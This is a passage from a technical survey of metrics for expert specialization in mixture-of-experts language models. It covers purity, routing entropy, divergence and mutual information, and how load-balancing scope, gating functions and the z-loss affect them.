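Falke and colleagues chose Wikipedia articles in eight languages with different scripts, in equal amounts, because they wanted realistic text with a known best division of labor among experts. Each 8,192-token training sequence contains a single language. They rejected four alternatives. Earlier routing research had used points drawn from Gaussian distributions, which are easy to separate but are not sequences of tokens. They tried text generated from artificial grammars, but the loss curves were unusually jagged. Text-classification datasets have clear labels but are too small, and an ordinary training mix has no clearly defined domains.

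The standard testbed model has 270 million parameters, uses 50 million of them per token and trains on about 10.5 billion tokens. Its single transformer layer has 32 experts, and each token selects four. That is exactly enough for each language to have four experts to itself, with every token of the language able to use all four. A purity of 1 would require all 32 experts, each with the same load, so the setup has no built-in conflict between perfect purity and perfect utilization.

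The reference router puts this arrangement into practice, but some tokens, such as digits and punctuation, can appear in any of the eight Wikipedias and so give no evidence of their language. Falke and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to recognize a token's language and used it to divide the tokens into domain-specific and generic ones. With attention, the mechanism through which a transformer draws on other tokens in the text, the classifier labeled even generic tokens correctly whenever a domain-specific token was in its context. Its accuracy was nearly perfect, so it could not separate the two groups. They had to remove attention to make it classify each token alone. The reference router uses the resulting labels to send domain-specific tokens to their own language's experts, and it worked best when the split between domain-specific and generic tokens was close to 50:50.

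This suggests that a purity of 1 is not ideal even in the testbed. If half of each language's tokens go to its own four experts and the other half are spread evenly over all 32, each expert's purity is 0.5 + 0.5/8, or about 0.56. A learned router could exceed that by sending each comma to the experts for the language of the surrounding sentence, which may not improve its predictions. Falke and colleagues treat the reference router as an upper bound on performance, but the bound holds only if language is the best basis for dividing tokens among experts, and a learned router could find a better one.

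### Purity and utilization across 98 configurations

Falke and colleagues trained 98 small models that differed in balancing method, scope and strength, and plotted each as a point with utilization on one axis and purity on the other. Raising the load-balancing loss coefficient λ at a fixed scope traces a curve. Exact assignment, Sinkhorn routing and expert-bias balancing each give a single point per scope because their strength could not be varied usefully. Utilization and purity typically settled after 25–30% of the training steps.

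The scope of balancing had the largest effect. Strong balancing at a small scope produced high utilization but low purity, while a large enough scope let models reach high values of both. Each sequence is in a single language, so perfectly even loads within every sequence would hold purity at its minimum of 0.125, just as they flatten domain frequencies. Four sequences drawn at random contain 3.3 languages on average, and sixteen contain 7.1. A group of sixteen therefore usually uses most of the experts, even if each language uses only its own four.

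The differences between methods were minor by comparison. Exact assignment necessarily had the best utilization, and Sinkhorn routing and expert-bias balancing came close to the load-balancing loss at its best strength. All four methods worked well at a large enough scope, which agrees with Qiu and colleagues' earlier comparison of the loss with expert-bias balancing. However, the testbed is a severe case for narrow balancing because every sequence is in a single language.

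None of these runs limited how many tokens an expert could accept. When Falke and colleagues added a capacity limit and dropped the surplus tokens, the highest purity that any configuration reached fell as the limit tightened. The models with the strongest balancing at a small scope now had the lowest validation loss, instead of those with the best combination of purity and utilization. The limit applies to each local group of tokens, so only strong local balancing avoids dropping many of them, and the damage from dropped tokens outweighed the benefit of specialization. A developer who compared scopes under a tight capacity limit could therefore wrongly conclude that narrow balancing is best in general, because the comparison would mostly reflect how many tokens each model dropped.

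### Whether purity predicts a better model

Across the 98 configurations, a score combining purity and utilization had a rank correlation of −0.80 with validation loss on the testbed data. Models with better scores thus tended to predict text better. Falke and colleagues then trained the same 98 configurations on Dolma3, and the correlation with validation loss there was only −0.28. (Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, fell from −0.58 to −0.18.)

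In both cases, the purity and utilization values came from the models trained on the testbed. The weaker correlation therefore compares the routing of one set of models with the losses of another set that has the same settings. Falke and colleagues conclude that validation loss on an ordinary training mix is too noisy at this size to reveal good routing. Separating eight scripts may also have little to do with predicting Dolma3, which is mostly web text. The stronger correlation is also partly due to the design, because the researchers chose the data so that a good model would have to separate the domains.

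A larger experiment favors their reading, at least on scope. They trained models with 9.6 billion parameters, 35 times the size of the small ones, on two trillion tokens of Dolma3. Each token used four of 128 experts in every other layer, and the load-balancing loss covered 4, 16 or 64 sequences. Utilization was about 0.96 in every run, but validation loss fell clearly as the scope widened. It improved most on specialized text, such as arXiv papers and mathematical web pages, and less on Common Crawl.

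Falke and colleagues take this as confirmation that a larger scope allows more specialization at the same utilization. They infer this specialization indirectly, from the lower loss. The pattern across text types makes the inference more plausible, because rare and distinctive domains should gain most if experts can specialize in them. But a larger scope could also improve prediction in other ways, such as by relaxing a constraint that interferes with learning. Measuring purity would help distinguish these explanations.

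### Layers, granularity and uneven matches

The standard testbed model has only one layer, but purity varies greatly between layers in deeper models. Falke and colleagues trained eight-layer transformers in which every other layer had experts. In the first expert layer, purity was low in every model, and utilization varied widely from model to model. In the last expert layer, purity was higher than in any of the one-layer models, and utilization was very high in every model. Averaging over layers would hide most of these differences, and comparing an early layer of one model with a late layer of another would mainly reflect depth. Falke and colleagues ask whether each layer should have its own balancing strength or scope.

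*Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a far larger model, with 155 billion parameters and 62 layers. Its developers used expert-bias balancing together with a sequence-level loss and measured routing on English, mathematics, code and four Asian languages. The busiest expert's excess load stayed fairly stable through most layers, but routing depended more on domain in deeper layers, and most in the last ones. The paper compares the domains' routing distributions instead of calculating purity, so only the direction of the change is comparable with the testbed.

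Finer-grained experts change the best balance between the two measures. Raising the granularity means multiplying the number of experts and the number selected per token by the same factor, and shrinking each expert by that factor. In the testbed, models with finer experts reached their lowest loss at lower utilization, which suggests that using every expert matters less when there are many small ones.

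Falke and colleagues also tried less neatly matched numbers of languages and experts, seven with 32 and eight with 40. Purity and utilization changed, but scope remained the most important factor. Part of the change in purity follows from the counts. With eight languages and 40 experts, each language can fill exactly five experts, so purity can still reach 1 under even loads. With seven languages and 32 experts, each language fills about 4.6 experts, so some experts must be shared and purity can reach only about 0.95 under even loads.

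### The ceiling for rare concepts

Most concepts that interest a person are much rarer than an eighth of all text, and for them even loads set a low limit on purity. An expert cannot receive more tokens with a given label than exist in the data. Dividing by the number of tokens the expert processes gives

p(label | e) ≤ p(label) / p(e)

where p(e) is the share of all tokens that select the expert. This equals the expert's load under top-1 routing and k times its load under top-k routing. The inequality is the earlier limit on domain frequency with expert and label exchanged. If a concept covers 5% of tokens and an expert has a load of 25% in a top-1 layer, the concept can fill at most a fifth of the expert.

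The shares that *SwaFlow* lists for Dolma3 show how tight the limit can be. For each source, the table gives the highest share of one expert's tokens that the source could supply if all experts had equal loads.

| Source | Share of Dolma3 tokens | Ceiling with 4 of 32 experts | Ceiling with 4 of 128 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 76.07% | 100% | 100% |
| Science PDFs | 13.57% | 100% | 100% |
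| Code | 6.89% | 55% | 100% |
| Mathematical web pages | 2.56% | 20% | 82% |
| arXiv | 0.86% | 7% | 28% |
| Wikipedia | 0.04% | 0.3% | 1.3% |

According to the textbook section on clustering, purity is easy to raise by using many clusters, and the last two columns show the same effect for experts. Increasing granularity alone does not have this effect. Going from 4 of 32 experts to 16 of 128 still gives each expert 12.5% of the tokens, so the purity ceiling does not change.

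The ceiling also favors models with uneven loads. If balancing is weak, a top-1 router can send the concept that covers 5% of tokens, and nothing else, to one expert, which then has a load of 5% and a purity of 1. With four evenly loaded experts, the router could also send the whole concept to one expert, but the concept's share of that expert's tokens would be 0.20. Lift has the same weakness, at 20 in the first model and 4 in the second. The domain frequency is 1 in both, because each router sends every token of the concept to a single expert.

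Purity may fail to detect specialization because it counts only the most common label in each expert. Suppose there are 100 tokens, 80 from web pages and 20 from code, and two experts with equal loads. If the router ignores the source, each expert gets 40 web tokens and 10 code tokens, and purity is 0.80. If the router sends all 20 code tokens to expert 1, along with 30 web tokens, purity is 0.60 for expert 1 and 1 for expert 2, so the average is again 0.80. Expert 1 now handles all of the code, but its most common label is still "web page". Li and colleagues regard a weighted purity near the floor as a sign that experts have little association with the labels, but that conclusion can be wrong when one label dominates.

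### From scripts to semantic concepts

Using equal amounts of text from languages in different scripts avoids both problems, because no language dominates and each is common enough to fill its experts. The testbed can therefore show whether a balancing regime lets the router separate domains that are easy to tell apart. If a regime prevents even that, it will probably also suppress separation by subject when whole sequences are about one subject.

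Success at separating scripts is weaker evidence of success at separating concepts. The classifier identified the language of about half the tokens without seeing any context, so much of the task is recognizing characters. Identifying a semantic concept usually requires context, because a word like "cell" can mean part of an organism or a room in a prison. Concepts also overlap, since a sentence can be about both medicine and statistics, while each testbed token has exactly one language. Purity requires one label per token, so choosing a single label where concepts overlap partly determines the result in advance.

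Routing in multilingual models trained on ordinary data also depends on language more in some layers than in others. Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, gave four models the same passages in English and 12 other languages and compared the average router weights. Routing differed most from English in the first and last layers, while the languages shared many experts in the middle layers. The pattern was clearest in Qwen3-30B-A3B and weakest in OLMoE. OLMoE is mainly an English model, and it showed the pattern only for languages it partly understands, such as French and Chinese. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) also reports shared experts in the middle layers and more separation in the earlier and later ones.

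In those middle layers, languages that were routed separately tended to be ones the models comprehended poorly. In OLMoE, the correlation between a language's routing difference from English and the model's reading-comprehension accuracy in that language was between −0.95 and −0.80 in all middle layers. Routing for Bambara, in which the models' comprehension was very poor, stayed separate throughout. High purity by language can therefore indicate poor comprehension in a layer where a capable model would route by meaning, but a one-layer testbed has no such layer.

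Bandarkar and colleagues also compared mathematical and medical text with general text, all in English. The differences in routing were largest in the middle layers, though weaker than those between languages. In the 155-billion-parameter model in *Let's Scale Step by Step*, the routing of code stood out in the early layers, while the routing of the four Asian languages stayed close to the average until the last few. The layers in which a model separates languages therefore don't reliably indicate where it separates subjects.

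Some experts may not correspond to any domain. According to *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026), experts in deep layers mostly perform narrow operations, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, and may take their tokens from any domain. Such an expert would have low purity by domain, although a person could easily recognize its function.

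## Routing entropy and the concentration of gate scores

Purity depends only on the largest count in each expert's row. Entropy takes all the shares into account, and papers often report it under the name "routing entropy". For shares p₁ to p_E that add up to 1, Shannon entropy is

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

in bits, where a share of zero contributes nothing. H is 0 if one expert has everything, and it reaches its maximum of log₂ E if all E experts have equal shares. Natural logarithms give the same quantity in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). Raising 2 to the power of H gives the effective number of experts, which is how many equally used experts would have the same entropy. Some papers divide H by log₂ E so that it runs from 0 to 1.

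### Three quantities with one name

The formula works for any set of shares, and researchers apply it to at least three.

| Quantity | Shares it summarizes | Low value | High value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load entropy | Each expert's share of all selections | A few experts do most of the work | Loads are even |
| Gate entropy | One token's gate scores, with the result averaged over tokens | The router strongly prefers a few experts for each token | Many experts are nearly tied |
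| Within-label entropy | Each expert's share of the selections by one label's tokens | The label's tokens use few experts | The label's tokens use many experts about equally |

*MoRE* (2026) uses "routing entropy" to mean load entropy, calculated from the number of tokens each expert receives over the full training set. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* uses the term for the entropy of expert use within one language.

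Low gate entropy has been interpreted both as a route to specialization and as a sign of collapse. *Toward Structural Multimodal Representations* (2026) adds a loss that lowers gate entropy, on the view that decisive routing reduces the overlap between experts and so strengthens specialization. *Routing Collapse in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) treats a normalized gate entropy of 0 as total collapse onto one expert. Its model handles inputs labeled with four emotions, and a single expert dominated three of them. A change to the router raised the normalized entropy from 0.241 to 0.537 and the effective number of experts from 1.88 to 3.25, but accuracy did not differ significantly. Low gate entropy accompanied collapse in this case, but it would have been just as low if each emotion had had its own expert.

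*Do Mixture-of-Experts Routers Benefit from Ensembling?* (2026) calculates "local" usage from each input's gate weights and "global" usage from the weights averaged over all inputs. If local usage is low and global usage is high, the router concentrates each input's weight on a few experts and sends different inputs to different experts. If both are low, it sends nearly all inputs to the same few experts. If both are high, it may not clearly favor any expert for any input.

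A router can be decisive and balance its loads without dividing tokens into categories a person would recognize. *Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization* includes a theorem that a slight advantage for one expert is enough to make routing decisive. When one expert predicts a token slightly better than the others, the gradient raises that expert's score and shifts weight toward it. The theorem holds the experts fixed during the router's update, but the favored expert then trains on more such tokens, which widens its advantage. The initial advantage does not have to follow a human category for this to happen.

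A fourth variant pools a token's expert use by expert number over all layers up to the current one. *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) takes an 11% lower value at the final layer as a sign of more specialization. In an ordinary model, experts with the same number in different layers are otherwise unrelated, so this measure would change if someone renumbered the experts.

### Low entropy in a nearly collapsed router

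The tables for Routers A, B and C contain selections but no gate scores, so we can compute only load entropy and within-domain entropy from them. Load entropy is 2 bits for Routers A and B and 0.58 bits for Router C. Each domain in Router A has shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, for a within-domain entropy of 1.36 bits. Router B has 2 bits in every domain. In Router C, domain 1 has an entropy of 0 and the others have 0.53 bits each, so the mean is 0.40 bits.

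Router C has the lowest within-domain entropy of the three because it sends almost every token to expert 1, whatever the domain. Low within-domain entropy is therefore not enough to show specialization.

Switching off balancing in a real model has a similar effect. Kimi-VL, which processes images and text, uses expert-bias balancing. *Lit Up but Not Needed* (2026) reports the effect of setting these biases to zero after training. The effective number of experts per layer for image tokens fell from 55 to 31, and the 16 busiest experts' share of image routing rose from 44% to 71%. The number of experts that served only images fell from 144 to 53, although entropy alone would suggest that image processing had become more specialized. The weights were the same in both conditions, so the biases alone caused these changes.

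The number of experts selected per token, k, also limits how low the entropy can go. Under top-k routing, no expert can receive more than 1/k of the selections, so load entropy and within-label entropy cannot fall below log₂ k. They can range from 3 to 6 bits in OLMoE-1B-7B, which selects 8 of 64 experts, and from 1 to 3 bits in Mixtral-8x7B, which selects 2 of 8. Dividing by log₂ E, where E is the total number of experts, makes both maximums 1 but leaves the minimums at 0.5 for OLMoE-1B-7B and 0.33 for Mixtral-8x7B.

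### Divergence from uniform, and from the overall load

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *DBES*, proposed a "routing specialization" score for comparing large models. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution p lies from a reference distribution q:

D(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/qᵢ)

Here p is a domain's distribution over experts, q is the uniform distribution, and the score is the average over layers. With a uniform reference, D equals log₂ E − H, so the score is the within-domain entropy turned upside down and has the same flaw. Replacing the uniform reference with the experts' overall loads repairs it, because the divergence then counts only what sets the domain apart from the rest of the text. (Averaged over domains in proportion to their size, the repaired score is the mutual information between experts and domains.)

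| Measure | Router A | Router B | Router C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load entropy, bits | 2 | 2 | 0.58 |
| Mean within-domain entropy, bits | 1.36 | 2 | 0.40 |
| Mean divergence from uniform, bits | 0.64 | 0 | 1.60 |
| Mean divergence from overall load, bits | 0.64 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Mean domain isolation | 0.69 | 0 | 0.01 |

The two divergences are identical when loads are even, so the uniform reference does not distort comparisons among models with perfectly balanced loads on the test text. However, it favors a weakly balanced model over a strongly balanced one.

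The last row of the table is domain isolation, another score from *DBES*. It is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between a domain's distribution over experts and those of the other domains. An expert that is used heavily in every domain makes the distributions more alike, which lowers isolation but raises the divergence from uniform.

Wang, Lu and colleagues scored five models on nine sets of text, including mathematics, medicine, law and code. The three Qwen3 models had divergences between 0.43 and 1.09, compared with 0.15 to 0.47 for GLM-4.6 and 0.10 to 0.31 for DeepSeek-R1. They concluded that the Qwen models specialize strongly and the other two distribute their work. Isolation was also generally higher for Qwen, at 0.37 to 0.64, compared with 0.26 to 0.42 for GLM-4.6 and 0.22 to 0.40 for DeepSeek-R1, so busy experts probably don't explain the whole gap between the models.

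A comparison within the Qwen family is less conclusive. Qwen3-30B has an "instruct" version and a "thinking" version, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Divergence was higher in the thinking version for eight of the nine sets (on medicine it rose from 0.90 to 1.09), and Wang, Lu and colleagues inferred that complex reasoning requires precise routing to specific experts. But isolation was lower in the thinking version for seven of the nine sets, and fell from 0.54 to 0.41 on one of the code sets. Both changes would be expected if the thinking version relied more on a common group of experts in every domain. The scores come from the tokens the models generated, and written-out reasoning may be worded similarly whether it concerns law or code.

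They also suggest adding the score to the training objective, alongside a load-balancing loss, so that training maximizes the divergence from uniform. The score by itself is highest if all domains use only the same k experts, which is complete collapse. Only the balancing term, applied over a mixture of domains, would steer the result toward Router A instead.

### Sums of gate scores

Entropy calculated from counts doesn't measure how highly the router scores the experts it selects. In their comparison of balancing scopes, Qiu and colleagues measured this by adding each token's k highest gate scores and averaging the sums by layer and domain. If all 64 experts in their smallest model had equal scores, the four highest would sum to 4/64, or 0.0625.

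Gate-score sums were higher in every layer with global-batch balancing than with microbatch balancing, which kept them low and nearly the same in all domains. With global-batch balancing, Chinese literature had more high-frequency experts than general English text, especially in layers 17 to 24, where its sums were also higher. Qiu and colleagues argue that the load-balancing loss and the z-loss, a penalty on large raw scores, both push gate scores toward uniformity, while only the language-modeling loss pushes them up. Higher sums would then mean that routing serves language modeling better.

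The balancing loss acts on each expert's average score over the tokens in its scope, so it does not always penalize confident routing. A router can give every token's highest-scoring expert a score near 1 and still have uniform averages if that expert differs across tokens. Within a microbatch from one domain, however, many tokens are likely to share their highest-scoring experts, and the loss then penalizes confident routing. The low sums under microbatch balancing are therefore partly a direct effect of the loss, like the flat domain frequencies, and are weak evidence about what the experts learned.

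A sum of gate scores also doesn't show how the total is divided among the experts, which affects entropy. Suppose four of 64 experts share a total score of 0.5 and the other 60 split the rest evenly. The entropy is 4.95 bits if each of the four has 0.125, but 4.16 bits if one has 0.47 and the other three have 0.01 each.

### Softmax, sigmoid and other gating functions

Qiu and colleagues also found that the model with expert-bias balancing over the global batch had sums between those of the microbatch model, which were lower, and those of the model with the global balancing loss, which were higher. But the bias-balanced model used a sigmoid to turn raw scores into gate scores, while the others used a softmax. Softmax scores add up to 1 across all experts. A sigmoid maps each raw score separately to a number between 0 and 1, so the scores of 64 experts can have any total between 0 and 64.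 If all raw scores were 0, the four highest softmax scores would add up to 0.0625 and the four highest sigmoid scores to 2.

Dividing the sigmoid scores by their total puts them on the same scale but does not make them equivalent. The table shows the results for the raw scores 2, 1, 0 and −1 from the first section. It includes the square root of the softplus, √(log(1 + eˣ)), which *DeepSeek-V4* uses instead of its predecessor's sigmoid.

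| Gating function | Scores after division by their total | Sum of the top two | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.64, 0.24, 0.09, 0.03 | 0.88 | 1.37 bits |
| Sigmoid | 0.37, 0.31, 0.21, 0.11 | 0.68 | 1.88 bits |
| Square root of softplus | 0.36, 0.29, 0.21, 0.14 | 0.65 | 1.92 bits |

All three functions select the same two experts. Adding 5 to every raw score would change neither the selection nor the softmax scores, but it would raise the entropy of the rescaled sigmoid scores to almost exactly 2 bits.

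So the lower sums of the bias-balanced model could come from the sigmoid alone. One might even have expected higher sums, since that model had no balancing loss to flatten its scores. The comparison between microbatch and global-batch loss balancing does not have this problem, because those models all used a softmax.

Models that balance load with expert biases tend to use a sigmoid gate because the method is easier to apply with a sigmoid than with a softmax. Wang and colleagues, who introduced the method, explain that under a softmax the gap between two experts' scores also depends on the scores of all the other experts. They made it work with a softmax by changing each bias in proportion to the load error instead of by a fixed step. Of two one-billion-parameter models with softmax gates, the one trained with a balancing loss had a perplexity of 9.604 and a maximum overload of 0.937, while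 the one balanced with biases had a perplexity of 9.599 and a maximum overload of 0.027. A pair like this, with the same gating function, would allow a fair comparison of gate entropy between the two balancing methods.

Many models also rescale the selected scores so that they add up to 1. *Distribution-Consistent Inference for Dynamic Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) gives the formula for both gating functions. Entropy calculated after this step covers only the k selected experts and cannot exceed log₂ k. In a top-1 model it is always 0, however evenly the router scored the experts.

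### Selection by a bias that the gate scores omit

Expert-bias balancing changes which experts are selected but not their gate scores, so the selected experts may not be the ones with the highest scores. For example, if four experts have scores of 0.60, 0.55, 0.50 and 0.45 and biases of −0.10, 0, 0 and 0.10, a top-2 layer selects experts 2 and 4, although expert 1 has the highest score and expert 4 the lowest. The two highest scores add up to 1.15, while the scores of the selected experts add up to 1.00, so "top-k sum" could mean either total.

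Biases can outweigh the router's scores. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) report that in some layers of the open model Kimi-K3, the bias overrides the router's first choice for more than 70% of tokens and occasionally promotes experts that the router ranked below 400th. Gate entropy in such a layer describes scores that the final selection of experts often does not follow.

Hernanz (2026), in *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance*, measured the strength of the bias by its span, the difference between the largest and the smallest bias in a layer. Sigmoid scores lie between 0 and 1, so if one expert's bias exceeds another's by 1, it ranks higher for every token. In small models with 55 million active parameters, the average span in the first mixture-of-experts layer was 0.084 with the optimizer AdamW and 0.194 with Muon, a newer optimizer that many open models use. (An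 optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into weight updates.)

Under Muon, the vectors entering one layer's router shared a large component, so every token favored the same experts, and the balancing bias took hundreds of training steps to cancel this preference. A preference common to all tokens can lower gate entropy without distinguishing one token from another, even when the biased selections are evenly spread across experts. Two models trained under the same balancing rule can therefore have different gate entropies because of their optimizers. An analyst who wants to know where tokens go should calculate entropy from the selections rather than the gate scores.

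### How the z-loss changes gate entropy

The z-loss keeps raw scores small to prevent numerical errors. For each token, it penalizes the square of log Z, where Z is the sum of the exponentials of the token's raw scores. Muennighoff and colleagues used it in OLMoE with the common weight of 0.001 and found that training had fewer spikes and reached a lower loss than without it, but ran about 2% slower.

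Kim (2026), in *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers*, derived its gradient. With the usual target of zero and a coefficient λ, the gradient for expert i's raw score is

2λ · log Z · pᵢ

where pᵢ is the softmax score. When log Z is positive, a training step lowers every raw score, but lowers the favorite's most. For the raw scores 2, 1, 0 and −1, log Z is 2.44. A deliberately large step, which subtracts exactly pᵢ from each score, turns them into 1.36, 0.76, −0.09 and −1.03. Their order and the selection stay the same, while gate entropy rises from 1.37 to 1.59 bits. When log Z is negative the effect reverses, and a step sharpens the scores.

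But a router can lower the penalty without raising its entropy. Subtracting 2.44 from all four raw scores would bring the penalty to zero and leave the softmax unchanged. The rest of the training determines how much a router flattens its scores and how much it only shifts them, so an analyst cannot correct for the z-loss with a formula.

The coefficient is also hard to compare between models because, as Kim points out, some implementations average the penalty over the selected experts and others sum it. Relative to an average over tokens and layers, the effective strength is 1/k in the first case and k in the second, a 64-fold difference when k is 8. Recent models may also use a z-loss alongside several other methods that affect the scores. *Beam Model Technical Report* reports using a z-loss of weight 10⁻⁵ with sigmoid gating, expert biases and a balancing loss on each sequence.

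### Over-concentrated and undifferentiated routing

In a 2026 post on the z-loss, Li, Jin and colleagues argue that developers often mistake it for a load-balancing tool. They trained models with about 50 billion parameters and 512 experts per layer, and they distinguish two ways routing can fail. Over-specialization is the well-known collapse of routing onto a few experts. In under-specialization, every expert gets its fair share of tokens, but several experts respond to similar tokens and add little that the others don't. Router C's behavior resembles over-specialization. Router B's domain table is consistent with under-specialization, although its experts could differ in ways the domain labels don't capture.

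Load entropy, maximum overload and the balancing loss can all look healthy even when a layer is under-specialized, so the post adds two diagnostics. One is the top-k margin, the gap in raw score between a token's highest-ranked expert and the last one selected. If the gap is small, the router scores the selected experts almost equally and could almost as easily have selected the experts ranked just below them.

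The second diagnostic applies the formula for maximum overload to the experts' total gate weights instead of their token counts. Suppose a top-2 layer sends half of its tokens to experts 1 and 2, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other half to experts 3 and 4, with weights of 0.5 each. All four experts receive the same number of tokens, so the usual maximum overload is 0. But expert 1 has 45% of the total gate weight, compared with an average of 25%, so the maximum overload by weight is 0.8.

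Li, Jin and colleagues applied both diagnostics to a model with softmax gating that selects eight experts per token, trained with a balancing loss on each sequence and no z-loss. With AdamW, they found that early layers were more prone to under-specialization and later layers to over-specialization. Adding a z-loss with a large coefficient made the last layer collapse but helped the first layers. The experts and the vectors that reach the router also change over a whole run, so neither result follows from the small flattening effect of a single step.

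Like gate entropy, the margin depends on the scale of the raw scores. Doubling all raw scores doubles the margin without changing which experts are selected, so margins are comparable between layers of one model only if their raw scores have similar scales, and between balancing regimes only with great caution. A small margin also does not prove that experts are redundant, since two experts with nearly equal scores may compute different things.

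The depth pattern may not be general either. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) found the opposite in a model with at most 84 million parameters, 1,024 tiny experts per layer and a router based on cosine similarity. The highest gate score averaged 0.29 in the first layer and 0.09 in the last, and loads were also less even in the first layer. They interpret this as coarse categorization in early layers and broader combinations of experts in later ones.

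The last layer's routing entropy of 4.92 nats has been described as approaching the maximum of 6.93, but it corresponds to an effective number of 137 equally weighted experts out of 1,024. It is also too low to be the entropy of the layer's loads. Those loads had a Gini coefficient (a measure of inequality that is 0 for equal shares) of 0.29, which with 1,024 experts rules out a load entropy below about 5.5 nats. The 4.92 nats must therefore measure the entropy of single tokens' gate scores, which can be fairly concentrated when the layer's loads are nearly equal.

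## Mutual information between experts and labels

Within-label entropy is low both when each label uses its own few experts and when all labels share the same few. Mutual information distinguishes these cases by comparing within-label entropy with load entropy. It measures how much knowing the selected expert reduces uncertainty about a token's label, and it is zero if all labels use the experts in the same proportions.

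### Mutual information from the table of counts

Dividing each cell of the table by the grand total gives p(e, l), the share of all selections that pair expert e with label l. Let p(e) be the expert's load and p(l) the label's share of the table. Then

I(expert; label) = Σ p(e, l) log₂ [p(e, l) / (p(e) · p(l))]

where the sum runs over all cells and empty cells contribute nothing. The fraction in brackets is the cell's lift, so mutual information is the average logarithm of lift over all selections. In Router A, 70% of selections have a lift of 2.8 and 30% have a lift of 0.4, which gives 0.7 × 1.49 − 0.3 × 1.32 = 0.64 bits. Router C's rare experts have a lift of 4, but they account for only 9% of selections, so they contribute just 0.18 bits.

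Since p(e, l)/p(l) is the share of label l's selections that go to expert e, the logarithm splits into log p(e | l) minus log p(e). Averaging both parts over all selections gives

I(expert; label) = H(expert) − H(expert | label)

Here H(expert) is load entropy, and H(expert | label) is within-label entropy averaged over the labels in proportion to their size. Rearranging gives H(expert) = I(expert; label) + H(expert | label), which splits load entropy into a part that the labels account for and a part that they don't. Load balancing raises load entropy but doesn't determine how much of it falls in each part. Mutual information is 2 − 1.36 = 0.64 bits for Router A, 2 − 2 = 0 bits for Router B and 0.58 − 0.40 = 0.18 bits for Router C.

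If two models have the same number of experts and perfectly equal loads, H(expert) is log₂ E in both, so the model with the lower within-label entropy always has the higher mutual information. With unequal loads, the two measures can rank models differently. Router C looks more specialized than Router A by within-domain entropy but less specialized by mutual information.

Mutual information and within-domain entropy may not be interchangeable even when loads are nearly equal. *Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control* (Hou and Yurtsever, 2026) compared several versions of OLMoE-1B-7B whose load entropy was always within 3% of its maximum. With 64 experts, 3% of the maximum is 0.12 nats. The mutual information between expert and domain in the original model was only 0.14 nats, so a small difference in load entropy could have changed how the versions ranked by within-domain entropy.

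Mutual information also detects patterns that purity misses. In the earlier example with 80 web tokens and 20 code tokens, purity was 0.80 whether the router ignored the source or sent all the code to one of two experts. Mutual information is 0 in the first case and 0.24 bits in the second.

Mutual information, like lift, depends on the mix of text. If domain 1 supplied half of all tokens and the other three domains shared the rest, Router A's mutual information would fall from 0.64 to 0.57 bits, even if it routed each domain exactly as before. Hou and Yurtsever avoid this by sampling the same number of tokens from every domain. *Let's Scale Step by Step* instead calculates each domain's distribution over experts and weights the domains equally.

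### Ceilings under top-k routing

Knowing which expert was selected cannot remove more uncertainty about the label than there was to begin with, so mutual information cannot exceed H(label). For M equally common labels, this limit is log₂ M bits.

Top-k routing also limits mutual information, because within-label entropy cannot fall below log₂ k and load entropy cannot exceed log₂ E. With equal loads, mutual information cannot exceed the smaller of H(label) and log₂(E/k). The second limit is 3 bits in OLMoE-1B-7B and 2 bits in Mixtral-8x7B. On seven equally common domains, where H(label) is 2.81 bits, Mixtral's routing in one layer could resolve at most 71% of the uncertainty about the domain, however well its experts specialized. In the testbed of Falke and colleagues, with eight languages and 4 of 32 experts per token, both limits are 3 bits.

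A similar expression appears in *Towards a Unified Theory of MoE* (Su and Liu, 2026), which proves that if the experts' total gate weights are equal, the mutual information between expert and input is at least log(E/k). The paper therefore interprets load balancing as a way to raise a lower bound on that information. But information about the input may not concern anything a person would recognize. For example, Router B sends each token to one of four equally loaded experts, so its selections carry 2 bits about which token it received, but they carry none about the domain.

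### What balance within every sequence rules out

If each sequence comes from a single domain and loads all experts equally, every domain also uses all experts equally, as the section on domain frequencies showed. Within-domain entropy is then log₂ E, the same as the load entropy, so the mutual information between expert and domain is zero. This holds for any k and any experts.

Router B satisfies these conditions and has no mutual information with domain. Now suppose that the tokens also belong to four word classes (nouns, verbs, function words and punctuation), and that each class makes up a quarter of every sequence. If Router B sent each class to its own expert, each expert would still get 25% of every sequence, but the mutual information between expert and word class would be 2 bits, the highest possible value. If Router B instead spread each class evenly over all four experts, the mutual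 information would be zero. The domain table would be the same in both cases, so an analyst could not use it alone to tell a perfectly specialized layer from an unspecialized one.

In real text, the share of each word class varies between sequences. If a sequence had few verbs, an exactly balanced router would have to send some other tokens to the verb expert, which would lower the mutual information somewhat.

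*Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization* proves that balance is compatible with strongly distinct experts for top-1 routing of one batch, which does not conflict with this result. The proof projects every token's vector onto an arbitrary direction, sorts the tokens by the result, and cuts the sorted list into E blocks of equal size, one per expert. The experts then receive separate slices of the space and equal loads, even if the batch is a single sequence from one domain. Because the direction is arbitrary, the slices need not match any label, and their mutual information with a human category could be anything from zero to the maximum. Balance therefore allows distinct experts, but the result about sequences shows that those experts cannot differ by domain when the scope is narrow.

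In practice a load-balancing loss only discourages imbalance, so mutual information with domain does not have to reach zero. How far it can rise depends on how uneven the loads within sequences remain. If each sequence has one domain, knowing the sequence says at least as much about the expert as knowing the domain does, which gives

I(expert; domain) ≤ log₂ E − (average load entropy within a sequence)

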